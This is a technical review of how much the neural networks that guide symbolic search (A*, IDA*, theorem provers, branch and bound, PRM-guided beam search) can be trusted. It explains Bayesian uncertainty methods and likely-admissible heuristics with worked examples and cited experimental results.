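# Estimating the Reliability of Neural Networks That Guide Symbolic Search: Bayesian and Conformal Methods

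## Neural guidance in symbolic search and what its errors cost

Many problems in mathematics, planning and logistics have a starting point, a set of legal moves, a goal, and too many sequences of moves to try them all. A symbolic search procedure works through these sequences by exact rules. It can apply a move, test whether the result is a goal, and go back to try another, but the rules alone give little indication of where to look first. Engineers now often steer the search with a neural network, called a neural guide, whose output may be a number or a ranking of moves. They train it on solved examples or on the records of earlier searches.

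The effect of a neural guide's mistakes depends on the search procedure that uses it. The same bad estimate may waste a few milliseconds in one kind of search and lose the only solution in another. Two families of methods try to measure how far the guide can be trusted. Bayesian methods place probability distributions over the network's weights or outputs. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples with known answers to turn the network's scores into sets or bounds that hold with a chosen probability.

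### Cost estimates in A* and IDA*

A search tree with only one real decision shows most of what can go wrong. Three moves, each of cost 1, lead from the start state S to states A, B and C. Reaching the goal costs a further 3 from A and 4 from B, and the goal cannot be reached from C. The best solution goes through A and costs 4, while the one through B costs 5.

A*, the standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths, keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet expanded (expanding a state means generating every state one move away). It ranks them by f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the cost so far and the heuristic h(s) estimates the remaining cost. It repeatedly expands the state with the lowest f until that state is the goal. With perfect estimates, f(A) is 1 + 3 = 4 and f(B) is 1 + 4 = 5, so A* goes through A and never expands B. IDA* searches depth first and turns back wherever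 f exceeds a limit. If it finds no goal, it starts over with the limit raised to the smallest f that exceeded the old one. This repeats work but needs memory only for the current path.

Both algorithms return a lowest-cost path if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. If the network puts h(A) at 6, then f(A) is 7, so A* expands B, reaches the goal at cost 5 and stops, missing the path through A with cost 4. IDA* cuts off A and returns the same cost-5 path. An underestimate does less harm. With h(A) correct and h(B) at 1, A* expands B first and finds the goal at cost 5, but A, with f = 4, is still ahead of that goal in the list. A* therefore expands A next and returns the right path after one extra expansion.

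Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, proved that if A* may reopen states after finding a lower-cost path to them, the excess cost of its final path is at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path. In the tree, the overestimate is 3 and the excess is 1. An h(A) of 3.5 would also be an overestimate, but the excess would be 0 because f(A) would stay below 5. The share of states that a network overestimates is therefore a poor measure of the excess cost it causes.

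Experiments on small puzzles bear this out. In *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, Sahay (2026) trained an ordinary network on the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 sliding-tile game. The network overestimated the distance to the goal for 34% of the test states, yet the paths that A* found with it were still optimal. These instances were easy, though. A classical hand-written heuristic solved them in about 18 expansions on average, which left little room for error. Sahay also tried a network trained and adjusted to keep its estimates low, this time on the 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Its paths showed no loss of optimality, but the search was slower, solving only 58% of the cubes within 1,000 expansions, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

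### Policies and values in proof search

Monte Carlo tree search allocates effort through repeated simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree from the root, adds a new state at the bottom, evaluates it, and uses the evaluation to update running averages back up the path. In modern versions, the network provides a policy, which assigns a probability to each available move, and a value function, which estimates how good a state is. On the way down, the search favors moves with high value or high policy probability, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried.

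Theorem provers use neural guidance to search a tree whose states are goals, the statements left to prove. A move is a tactic, a command that reduces a goal to simpler subgoals, and a proof is complete when no subgoals remain. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) gives the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5 by applying the transitivity of equality with 4 + 1 as the middle term. That leaves 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the latter is true by definition. Applying transitivity this way requires choosing a middle term, and in the paper's prover, GPT-f, a language model chose it. GPT-f then worked on the open goal reached by the tactics with the highest summed log-probability.

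A current system of this kind runs inside Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every proof. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters, Reaper-1, to propose tactics and to estimate how many more tactics a proof will need. Their search scores each move it has already tried by

γ^(k−1) + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

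where k is the estimated number of tactics remaining, counting this one, γ is 0.99, P is the policy's probability for the move, N and n count visits to the current state and to the move, and c is a weight that grows slowly with N. If the costs in the small tree are numbers of tactics, the first term is 0.970 for A and 0.961 for B. The difference is slight, so the visit term can overturn it, and a branch that the network undervalues gets further chances.

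A bad guide can send simulations into C. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) points out that this is worse than a poor move in chess, which need not lose the game, because a tactic may leave a subgoal that nobody can prove, and the search can use much of its budget on it. A bad guide can therefore waste time or make the search miss a proof that it would otherwise have found within its budget, but it cannot make a false statement pass. When Reaper-1's search marks the root as solved, the system replays the tactics from the beginning and submits the finished proof to Lean's ordinary checks, because a tactic can defer an obligation that the search tree does not record.

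The harm done by bad guidance varies a good deal. Reaper-1 proved 195 of the 244 competition problems in the miniF2F test set. With every value fixed at zero, it still proved 193, and on those the average proof grew from 16.5 tactics to 17.4. However, the search budget was generous, with up to 8,192 simulations per attempt and 32 attempts per problem. With its values switched on, the system already proved 188 problems at 512 simulations. Lample and colleagues saw a larger drop when they removed their value network, which they call a critic, with the share of test theorems proved in the formal language Metamath falling from 57.4% to 52.2%. Their searches also produced the training data for later versions of the model, so bad guidance had more time to do harm.

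*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) uses the value function to choose which failed proof to repair. Each node of its search tree is a complete but failed Lean proof. With a 32-billion-parameter prover and 256 attempts, this method solved 110 Putnam competition problems, compared with 104 when nodes were picked at random. With 64 attempts, both methods solved 63. The procedure gives every node some chance of selection, so a low score delays a branch without removing it.

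### Branching in integer programming

An integer program is the problem of finding whole-number values for variables that minimize an objective under linear constraints. In branch and bound, the solver starts with the whole problem, S, and solves it without the whole-number requirement, which is easier and gives a lower bound on the objective. If a variable equals 2.5 in that solution, the solver splits S into branch A, where the variable is at most 2, and branch B, where it is at least 3. It bounds each branch the same way and discards any branch whose bound is no lower than the objective value of a whole-number solution it has already found.

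Here the guide picks the variable to split on, so it determines what A and B are. *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Cappart, Chételat and colleagues, 2021) says that this choice greatly affects the size of the tree and therefore the running time. A rule called strong branching chooses very well but takes too long to compute in practice, so researchers have trained networks to imitate it with less computation. A poor imitation produces a bigger tree. The bounds remain valid whichever variable the network picks, so a solver that runs to the end still returns an optimal solution, and one that stops early can still report how far from optimal its best solution might be.

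### Step scores and irreversible pruning

Searches over a language model's reasoning have no such protection. The states are partial solutions in ordinary prose, and a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores each step, replaces the heuristic. Beam search generates a batch of candidate next steps, keeps the few with the highest scores and deletes the rest. If A, B and C score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 and the beam keeps one candidate, it keeps C and deletes A for good, and the problem goes unsolved. No checker examines the final answer, so the user may receive a wrong one. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes the two errors as unequal, since too low a score can permanently remove a good branch, while too high a score wastes budget on a bad one. With a narrow beam, scoring a bad branch too high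 can also remove a good one.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined failed beam searches step by step. In 77% to 89% of them, the candidates at some step included a viable partial solution but the beam kept none. A partial solution counted as viable if any of 4 or 16 sampled completions reached the right answer. This test counts some lucky guesses as viable and misses some good starts that are hard to finish, so the percentages are rough, but they are high enough that the scorer must be a large part of the problem.

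Generating more candidates does not reliably help, which may be because each additional hopeless candidate could outscore a good one. If each hopeless candidate has an independent 5% chance of outscoring the only good candidate, at least one will do so about 30% of the time when there are 7 hopeless candidates and about 96% of the time when there are 63. Joo and Klabjan prove a more careful version of this result for scores with random noise. However, a larger set of candidates usually also includes more good ones, which counteracts this effect. In experiments by Yu and colleagues with two 7-billion-parameter models, guided search did much better than independent sampling when both methods produced few solutions, but worse when both produced many.

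Keeping the alternatives is not enough. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested greedy best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree and deletes nothing. Over 23 sets of mathematics problems, it averaged 46.0% accuracy, against 72.7% for sampling eight complete solutions and picking the one with the best final score. Greedy best-first search stops at the first complete answer it reaches, so the branches it has kept are of no use unless a checker can reject that answer.

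### When the network supplies the facts

In all these searches the network affects only the order or extent of the work, and the rules operate on correct descriptions of the states. Some systems also use a network to produce those descriptions. In a neuro-symbolic concept-based model, for example, a network recognises concepts in the input and logical rules derive the answer from them. Suppose a network reads the costs in the small tree from a photograph and misreads the 3 between A and the goal as an 8. Even with a perfect heuristic, A* then returns the route through B, which is optimal only for the misread costs. More search time cannot correct this error. The same problem can arise in formal proof if a network translates the theorem into Lean, because Lean checks the proof of the translated statement but not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

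### Kinds of uncertainty and what a search needs from them

A guide's estimates can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, and more data would reduce it. For example, a network has trained on few states like A, so its estimate of 6 is close to a guess. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains with any amount of data. It can arise even in a puzzle, where each state has one fixed distance to the goal, because a network given only the corner pieces of a Rubik's Cube must give the same estimate to many cubes with different distances. It also arises with language models, where a half-finished solution may lead to the right answer in six continuations out of ten.

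A guide is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the states it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. Coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the true answer or that a bound holds. If a guide gives every state a lower bound on remaining cost, 90% coverage means that the true cost is at least the bound for 90% of states. Coverage can be much lower than this average among deep states, and the search itself selects which states to visit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training or calibration data, as when a network trained on cubes scrambled with at most six moves is given one scrambled with fourteen.

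Search algorithms use these estimates differently. Greedy best-first search uses only their order, so doubling every estimate doesn't change its behavior. A* adds each estimate to the length of the path so far, so the differences between estimates also matter. Futuhi and Sturtevant show that adding the same constant to every estimate, including the goal's, leaves A* unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant does not. When Sahay multiplied the ordinary network's estimates on the 2×2 cube by 1.5, which kept the ranking of states the same, A* solved 82% of the cubes instead of 74%, and its paths went from 0.03% to 2.1% longer than optimal.

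Other searches need correct probabilities. Lample and colleagues treat a goal's value as its chance of being provable and multiply the values of its subgoals, assuming for simplicity that these are independent. Suppose tactic A leaves one subgoal with a 0.5 chance and tactic B leaves two with 0.6 each. A is better, at 0.5 against 0.36. An overconfident critic that turns 0.5 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.9 still ranks the subgoals correctly, but it scores B above A, at 0.81 against 0.7. Some evidence suggests that such errors matter in practice. When Lample and colleagues trained their critic on all-or-nothing targets, 1 for solved goals and 0 for the rest, the prover solved 63.1% of a set of mathematical identities, compared with 78.1% for graded targets and 65.6% for no critic. On Metamath, though, the all-or-nothing critic did about as well as the graded one.

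Calibrated probabilities do not guarantee a useful ranking either. Two of the three moves from S lead to the goal, so a guide that gives every move a two-thirds chance of leading there is perfectly calibrated over the three but does not help the search choose among them.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs is a separate requirement. A guide can rank well and be calibrated on the problems it trained on, then assign C a confident 0.95 on a problem unlike any of them. Guides do perform worse on such problems. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Level 4 of the MATH benchmark, with 32 finished solutions, guided search solved 19.3 percentage points fewer problems than plain sampling. The deficit was 25.8 points when the training data left out Level 4. Cinquin and colleagues also found that their PRM's scores tracked correctness less closely on problem sets outside its training data. Neither experiment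 tested whether this decline could be detected from the scores, which a search with no other information would need to do before deleting a branch.

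## Estimating a guiding network's uncertainty with Bayesian methods

Ordinary training picks one setting of a guide's weights, although many other settings would fit the training data about equally well. The outputs of these settings may be similar for one state and very different for another, but a search that uses only one setting cannot detect this. Bayesian methods keep many settings, give more influence to the more plausible ones, and use the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty.

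### The posterior and the predictive distribution

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The prior, p(w), is this distribution before training, typically a Gaussian centered on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

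p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

To predict the cost y from a state s to the goal, the model averages over the posterior:

p(y | s, D) = ∫ p(y | s, w) p(w | D) dw.

The result is the predictive distribution. This integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so programs approximate it by averaging the predictions of a limited number of weight settings.

The spread that matters is in the network's outputs rather than its weights. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a network has more units than the task needs, many weights keep roughly the spread they had under the prior, because changing them together in certain ways leaves the function the same. Uncertainty about the weights can therefore be large even when there is almost none about the cost.

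### Splitting the variance

Suppose each weight setting w yields a mean μ_w(s) and a variance σ²_w(s) for the cost. By the law of total variance,

Var(y | s, D) = E_w[σ²_w(s)] + Var_w[μ_w(s)].

The first term, the average of the variances, is the aleatoric part. The second, the variance of the means, is the epistemic part, which shrinks as more data narrow the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the split depends on the model as well as on the world. For example, a network given a whole cube could learn to predict the variation that is aleatoric for a network given only the corner pieces.

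For example, an ensemble of five separately trained networks might estimate the cost from one state as 18, 20, 21, 19 and 22. The mean is 20, and the squared deviations add up to 10. Dividing by 4 gives an epistemic variance of 2.5. (Gillis and Trappenberg's formula divides by the number of members, which gives 2.0. Dividing by one less corrects for the five networks being only a sample of those that training could have produced.) If the members' own variances average 4, the total variance is 6.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.55. A Gaussian with this mean and variance has its 10% quantile at 20 − 1.28 × 2.55, or about 16.7. Under this Gaussian, the true cost has a 90% chance of being at least that high.

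Five members give only a rough estimate of the epistemic variance. If they are independent draws from a Gaussian, the variance's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 21, and the 10% quantile could lie anywhere from 17.2 down to 13.6. The Gaussian shape matters much less here, since an equal mixture of the five members' Gaussians has a 10% quantile of about 16.8.

The same law applies to a value function that estimates the chance of success. If every member gives a half-finished proof a 0.5 chance, the variance of the outcome is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If half the members give it 0 and the other half 1, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. The average estimate is 0.5 in both cases, so a search that receives only the average cannot distinguish them.

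### Why a variance output is not enough

The members' own variances usually come from a second output, called a variance head. Engineers train it by maximum likelihood, together with the mean, by minimizing

½ log σ²(s) + (y − μ(s))² / (2σ²(s))

over the training examples. For a fixed mean, the best σ² is the average squared error at that state. The head therefore learns how widely the training costs scatter around the prediction, which is different from how far the prediction itself might be off.

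Suppose the training data contain two states that look identical to the network, with costs of 18 and 22. The best fit is a mean of 20 and a variance of 4. With 10,000 such states, half at 18 and half at 22, the best fit is the same, but the uncertainty about the mean, roughly σ²/n, falls from 2 to 0.0004. A single example is worse, because the network can match its cost exactly and then lower the loss without limit by shrinking the variance toward zero. Where there are no examples, the loss doesn't directly constrain the head, so its output is an extrapolation.

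Training the variance head can also make the predicted mean less accurate. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this loss divides each example's gradient by the predicted variance, so regions the network fits poorly get too little weight. Once the head assigns a high variance to a hard group of states, errors on those states do little to correct the mean.

### Ways to approximate the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to maximize

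E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. The first term favors a narrow q around weights that fit the data, and the second favors a wide q close to the prior. The common mean-field version gives every weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent. This doubles the number of parameters. At each search node, the program then has to draw several weight settings from q and run the network once with each.

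Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training method if the network already uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. The program keeps dropout on during the search, runs the network repeatedly on the same state and uses the spread of the outputs as its estimate of uncertainty. That spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. If dropout removes each unit in the last hidden layer with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of a linear output is p/(1−p) times a sum that depends only on the activations and weights. With the weights held fixed, raising p from 10% to 20% multiplies the variance by 2.25, even though what the network has learned about the state is unchanged.

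The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian over the weights of an ordinary trained network, centered on their trained values. Its covariance comes from the curvature of the log-posterior at that point, so directions in which the fit worsens quickly get a small variance. A full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so many implementations apply the approximation only to the last layer. If that layer computes a cost estimate from features φ(s), the epistemic variance is φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s), where Σ is the covariance of the layer's weights. Computing this variance takes one network pass and a comparatively small matrix product per node, but it omits uncertainty about the features.

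The Laplace approximation often underfits when applied to the whole network, meaning that weights drawn from the Gaussian fit even the training data badly. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), attributes this to a mismatch in shape. The weight settings that leave the network's function unchanged form curved surfaces, while the Gaussian extends in straight lines and soon leaves them. A common remedy is to make predictions with a linear approximation of the network around the trained weights.

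Ensembles have no explicit posterior. Each member starts from different random weights and often ends in a separate region of good solutions, whereas variational inference, dropout and Laplace usually describe the region around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the good results of ensembles mainly to this difference. Ensembles that use fewer resources by sharing most of their weights can lose the advantage. BatchEnsemble's members, for example, differ only by small multipliers on a common set of weights, and the survey reports that they compute nearly the same function.

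Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method, but it takes a great deal of computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. If it runs long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on a 20-layer image classifier with 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, each step required a gradient over the whole training set, and the full run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

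A search makes many predictions, so the method's computing time for each one adds up. The table below is for a search that evaluates 10,000 nodes one at a time, assuming that one network pass takes a millisecond.

| Method | Training cost | Network passes per node | Time for 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Last-layer Laplace, closed form | 1×, plus a curvature calculation | 1 | slightly over 10 seconds |
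| Ensemble of 5 | 5× | 5 | 50 seconds |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 1× | 20 | 3.3 minutes |
| Mean-field variational, 50 samples | about 2× | 50 | 8.3 minutes |
| HMC, 720 samples | hundreds of thousands of times more | 720 | 2 hours |

Practitioners can choose how many passes to run. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses 3 ensemble members and 20 dropout passes in its comparisons, while Izmailov and colleagues used 50 variational samples and 720 HMC samples. Running the passes in parallel takes less time if the hardware has spare capacity. The extra passes would also add a smaller share to the total running time in a theorem prover that spends most of its time executing tactics.

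### What the Bayesian guarantee covers

A 90% credible interval is one that contains 90% of the model's probability after it has taken the data into account. If the prior and the likelihood are right, such intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, on average over the prior. More exactly, suppose that nature draws the weights from the prior, then draws the training data and the true cost from the likelihood with those weights. If C(D) is the interval computed from the data, then

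P(y ∈ C(D)) = E_D[P(y ∈ C(D) | D)] = E_D[0.9] = 0.9.

The middle step uses the exact posterior. It also holds for each state separately, given the data, which is convenient for search. A search that favors states with low estimates tends to pick states the network has underestimated. If the model is correct, the posterior already accounts for this, and the interval for a selected state still contains the true value with 90% probability, as long as the search selects states using only the data and the estimates.

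A bound that holds 90% of the time on average over the prior can hold much less often for some puzzles. Suppose the true costs of a group of puzzles follow a Gaussian with mean 20 and variance 4, and the program has one measurement of each cost, with an error variance of 4. The posterior mean is halfway between 20 and the measurement, the posterior variance is 2, and the 90% lower bound is 1.8 below the posterior mean. Over all the puzzles, the bound holds exactly 90% of the time. It holds 96.5% of the time for puzzles with a true cost of 20, but only 43% of the time for those with a true cost of 16, because the prior pulls their estimates upward. The failures are therefore concentrated among states that are closer to the goal than usual, where an overestimate can cause A* to miss a short path.

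### When the model or the posterior is wrong

With the wrong prior, the bounds miss their stated coverage even on average. If the same program moves to puzzles whose costs average 16 but keeps a prior centered on 20, its 90% bounds hold for only 45% of the puzzles.

Enough measurements of each puzzle would correct a bad prior of this kind, but more data would not correct a wrong likelihood. Guides often train on costs from earlier searches, which may not have found the shortest paths. If those paths were on average two moves too long and the likelihood didn't account for this, every ensemble member would learn costs that were two moves too high, and their predictions would agree as closely as before. In the five-member example, the correct mean would be 18 instead of 20, and the true cost would fall below the 16.7 bound 31% of the time instead of 10%. Training on a million more such paths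 would reduce the epistemic variance but not the bias.

Approximating the posterior adds further error, even if the model is right. Suppose the posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent and gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the cost estimate is the sum of the two weights, its epistemic variance should be 3.8, but the approximation makes it 0.38. A lower bound on the sum that is meant to hold with 90% probability then holds with only 66% under the true posterior. If the estimate is instead the difference between the weights, the approximation overstates the variance, giving 0.38 instead of 0.2. Widening all the intervals by the same factor therefore won't correct them, even though variational methods have a reputation for overconfidence.

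### How good the cheap approximations are

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples to check faster methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They measured how often each method's top answer matched HMC's. One HMC run agreed with the others on 94.0% of test images, which is a rough ceiling for the faster methods. An ensemble of 50 networks agreed with HMC on 91.5%, mean-field variational inference on 88.8% and a single ordinary network on 85.5%. The ensemble therefore came closer to the Bayesian answer than mean-field variational inference, which is designed to approximate it.

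However, approximating the posterior more closely did not improve calibration. The ensemble and the variational network were the best calibrated, while HMC tended to be underconfident. HMC was also less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted images (70.9% against 77.0%). If the sampling was as good as the checks suggested, the likely cause is the model's assumptions, which accurate sampling cannot correct.

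Kobialka and colleagues compared the methods again on CIFAR-10, with a small network of about 76,000 parameters. They scored each by the average log-probability it gave to the right answer, where higher is better and a uniform guess scores −2.30. The Laplace approximation scored −1.67, mean-field variational inference −0.84, and an ensemble of ten −0.53. Starting sampling chains from the ten ensemble members raised the score to −0.51. Training took between 12 and 16 minutes for every method, so the approximations meant to be faster saved no time here.

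Their regression experiments, on networks of about 700 parameters, are harder to interpret. On airfoil noise data, last-layer Laplace had a smaller prediction error than the ensemble (0.24 against 0.27) but a much worse log score (−1.06 against −0.29). Laplace and the variational method both scored close to −1 on all four data sets, although their errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. A Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 would score about the same, so their intervals were probably far too wide. This may be due as much to the noise setting as to the approximation of the posterior.

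The evidence is mixed on whether making each ensemble member Bayesian is worthwhile. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that sufficiently large plain ensembles generally match or outperform ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. Kobialka and colleagues found the opposite on the airfoil data, where ten sampling chains scored 0.77 and 125 plain members with about the same running time scored 0.03. The results may differ because the networks in the airfoil test were small enough to make long sampling chains practical.

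The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg ranks ensembles first among the established methods, based mostly on image benchmarks from 2019 to 2021. It also cites work in which their advantage narrowed once each ensemble's members were properly calibrated. None of these experiments measured uncertainty inside a search, where the states are not a random sample and neighboring states are likely to share errors.

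### Using the estimates without a guarantee

An ensemble's 90% interval is not guaranteed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but many searches can still use it. In theorem proving and branch and bound, results stay valid however poor the guide is, so an engineer can measure whether the search solves more problems with the estimate than without it. The ensemble's spread may be useful even when its scale is wrong, as long as it is larger for states with larger errors, and conformal methods can later correct the scale using held-out problems. The case for using such an interval is much weaker in a beam search that permanently deletes branches or an A* search that must return an optimal path.

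An ensemble should be compared with a single network given the same amount of computation, as Gillis and Trappenberg recommend for uncertainty methods in general. Reaper-1, the Lean prover described earlier, solved only seven more problems when its limit rose from 512 simulations per attempt to 8,192. If each simulation needs one network pass, an ensemble of five copies could run about 1,600 simulations with the computation a single network uses for 8,192. The ensemble would then start at most about seven problems behind, so even a modest improvement in guidance could make up the difference. This would be much harder in a search where the number of solved problems still rises steeply with the number of nodes.

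## Bayesian heuristics for A* and IDA*

A predictive distribution gives a range of possible costs for each state, but A* and IDA* use a single number. The mean is a poor choice if the path must be optimal. Even if the distribution is correct and symmetric, the mean overestimates the true cost for about half the states.

Ernandes and Gori (2004), in *Likely-admissible and sub-symbolic heuristics*, proposed a weaker requirement than admissibility for learned heuristics. A heuristic is likely-admissible if it stays at or below the true cost with a chosen probability α. They trained neural networks with a loss that pushed estimates downward. On the 15-puzzle, the 4×4 sliding-tile game, IDA* with these networks found optimal solutions in half the cases. It took 1/500 of the time it needed with the Manhattan distance, an admissible heuristic that adds up how far each tile is from its place.

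That loss offered no way to set α in advance. Marom and Rosman (2020), in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics*, set it with the predictive distribution of a Bayesian neural network. The search uses the value y_α for which

P(y_α ≤ y | s) = α,

where y is the true cost from state s. For a Gaussian with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ, y_α is ŷ − z_α σ, where z_α is 1.28 for α = 0.9 and 0 for α = 0.5. In the earlier example of five networks with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.55, the search would use 16.7 at α = 0.9 and 14.1 at α = 0.99. A higher α makes overestimates rarer, but the search expands more states.

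### The lower bound on finding an optimal path

Suppose the shortest path has L moves. It passes through L states before the goal, and the search is sure to return an optimal path if the heuristic overestimates at none of them. Each state escapes an overestimate with probability α. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so

P(optimal path) ≥ α^L.

This is only a lower bound because the search can return an optimal path despite some overestimates.

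Independence is doubtful, since neighboring states give the network similar inputs and its errors on them tend to be similar. This correlation makes a path without overestimates more likely. If the network always overestimated either every state on a path or none, the chance of none would be α instead of α^L. The bound can fail if the overestimates are spread evenly. For example, if every path of ten moves had exactly one overestimated state, each state could still have a 0.9 probability of not being overestimated. The formula would then give at least a 35% chance of a path without overestimates, when the true chance is zero. With no assumption about dependence, the chance is at least 1 − L(1 − α), which at α = 0.9 is already zero for ten moves. Conformal methods, discussed later, can avoid the problem of dependence between states by setting one bound for a whole path.

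### Choosing training tasks by uncertainty

Optimal solutions for training often take too much computation to find. An earlier bootstrap method by Arfaee, Zilles and Holte therefore tried to solve random tasks within a time limit, trained a network on the plans it found, and repeated the cycle with the improved heuristic. Marom and Rosman point out that this method wastes time on tasks that are still too hard. They also note that its plans are not optimal, so the network learns to overestimate costs, which leads to worse plans in the next round.

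Their own method chooses tasks using epistemic uncertainty, which it estimates with a weight-uncertainty network, a type of mean-field variational network. The prior on the weights is wide, with a variance of 10, so predictions vary a lot for states unlike the training data. To create a task, the program moves backward from the goal. At each step, it uses 100 sampled weight settings to compute the epistemic variance of every state it could move to, then picks one at random, favoring those with high variance. It stops at the first state whose variance reaches 1 and starts the new task there. Training lowers the variance of states near the goal, so later tasks start farther away.

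Each round generates ten tasks, and IDA* tries to solve them with y_α as the heuristic. The states on the resulting plans join the training data, labeled with their cost to the goal along the plan. α starts at 0.99. If IDA* solves fewer than six of the ten tasks in time, the program lowers α by 0.05, to a minimum of 0.5. The network then trains until its epistemic variance is below 0.64 on all the training states. If the variance is still too high on any state after 5,000 steps, the next round gives the prior less weight.

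Marom and Rosman tested the choice of tasks separately by training ordinary networks on 200 tasks from the 15-puzzle, with a limit of one second per task. When uncertainty determined the training tasks, the program solved 93.3% of them and, using the resulting heuristics, 60.6% of the test tasks. The alternative was to start each round's tasks a fixed number of random moves farther from the goal than the previous round's. With four moves per round, the best of six settings, the program solved 61.8% of the training tasks and 51.4% of the test tasks. With one move per round, it solved every training task but only 38.6% of the test tasks, probably because the training tasks were too easy to teach the network much. These results are good evidence that the epistemic estimates rank states well, but not that their scale is correct.

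### Results in four domains

The main experiments covered the 15-puzzle, the 5×5 24-puzzle, sorting a stack of 24 pancakes by flipping the top part of it, and arranging 15 blocks into one tower. In the last three domains, the network's inputs included admissible heuristics from pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances in simplified versions of a puzzle. The search then used the maximum of y_α and these admissible values. The plain network in the table outputs only a cost estimate, which the search used in both training and testing.

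| Domain | Heuristic | Seconds per task | Nodes generated (millions) | Average excess cost | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | Plain network | 2.3 | 3.1 | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| | α = 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.4% | 52.3% |
| | α = 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.3 | 2.5% | 65.2% |
| | Manhattan distance | 80.7 | 363 | 0% | 100% |
| 24-puzzle | Plain network | 25 | 11.7 | 11.3% | 0% |
| | α = 0.5 | 189 | 99.2 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
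| | α = 0.9 | 1,371 | 628 | 2.6% | 20.0% |
| | Pattern databases | not reported | 65,135 | 0% | 100% |
| 24 pancakes | Plain network | 1 | 0.2 | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| | α = 0.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 53.2% |
| | α = 0.9 | 199 | 54.1 | 1.3% | 72.4% |
| | Gap heuristic | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |
| 15 blocks | Plain network | 21 | 31.2 | 7.1% | 38.4% |
| | α = 0.5 | 38 | 69.7 | 1.0% | 84.8% |
| | α = 0.9 | 54 | 112 | 0.07% | 98.4% |

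On the 15-puzzle, α = 0.9 gave much better plans than the plain network, but the search generated almost ten times as many nodes. Most of the improvement must come from training rather than from the low quantile. At α = 0.5 the search uses the mean, as it does with the plain network, but the excess cost still fell from 10.8% to 3.4% with less than twice the nodes. This is probably because the search found shorter plans to train on when it used the cautious heuristic, although the extra variance output also changed the loss. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of optimal plans by a further 13 percentage points but multiplied the nodes by 5.6. The quantile mattered more on the 24-puzzle, where almost no plans were optimal at α = 0.5.

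### What α means in practice

The 15-puzzle test tasks have optimal solutions of 53 moves on average. Since 0.9^53 is about 0.004, the bound guarantees an optimal plan only 0.4% of the time, while the measured rate was 65.2%. The bound is about 0.002% for the 24-puzzle, 9% for the pancakes and 10% for the blocks. Bounds this low are compatible with almost any result, so the experiments do not confirm that the probabilities they are based on are right. α would have to be about 0.992, rather than 0.9, to guarantee an optimal plan 65% of the time on a path of 53 moves.

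Part of the gap arises because overestimates of less than two moves count against α but cannot make the plan suboptimal. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the solutions from a given state either all have an even number of moves or all have an odd number, so a suboptimal plan is at least two moves too long. By Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem, the excess cost of A* is at most the largest overestimate on an optimal path. The same bound holds for IDA*, because its limit on f never rises above the highest f on that path.

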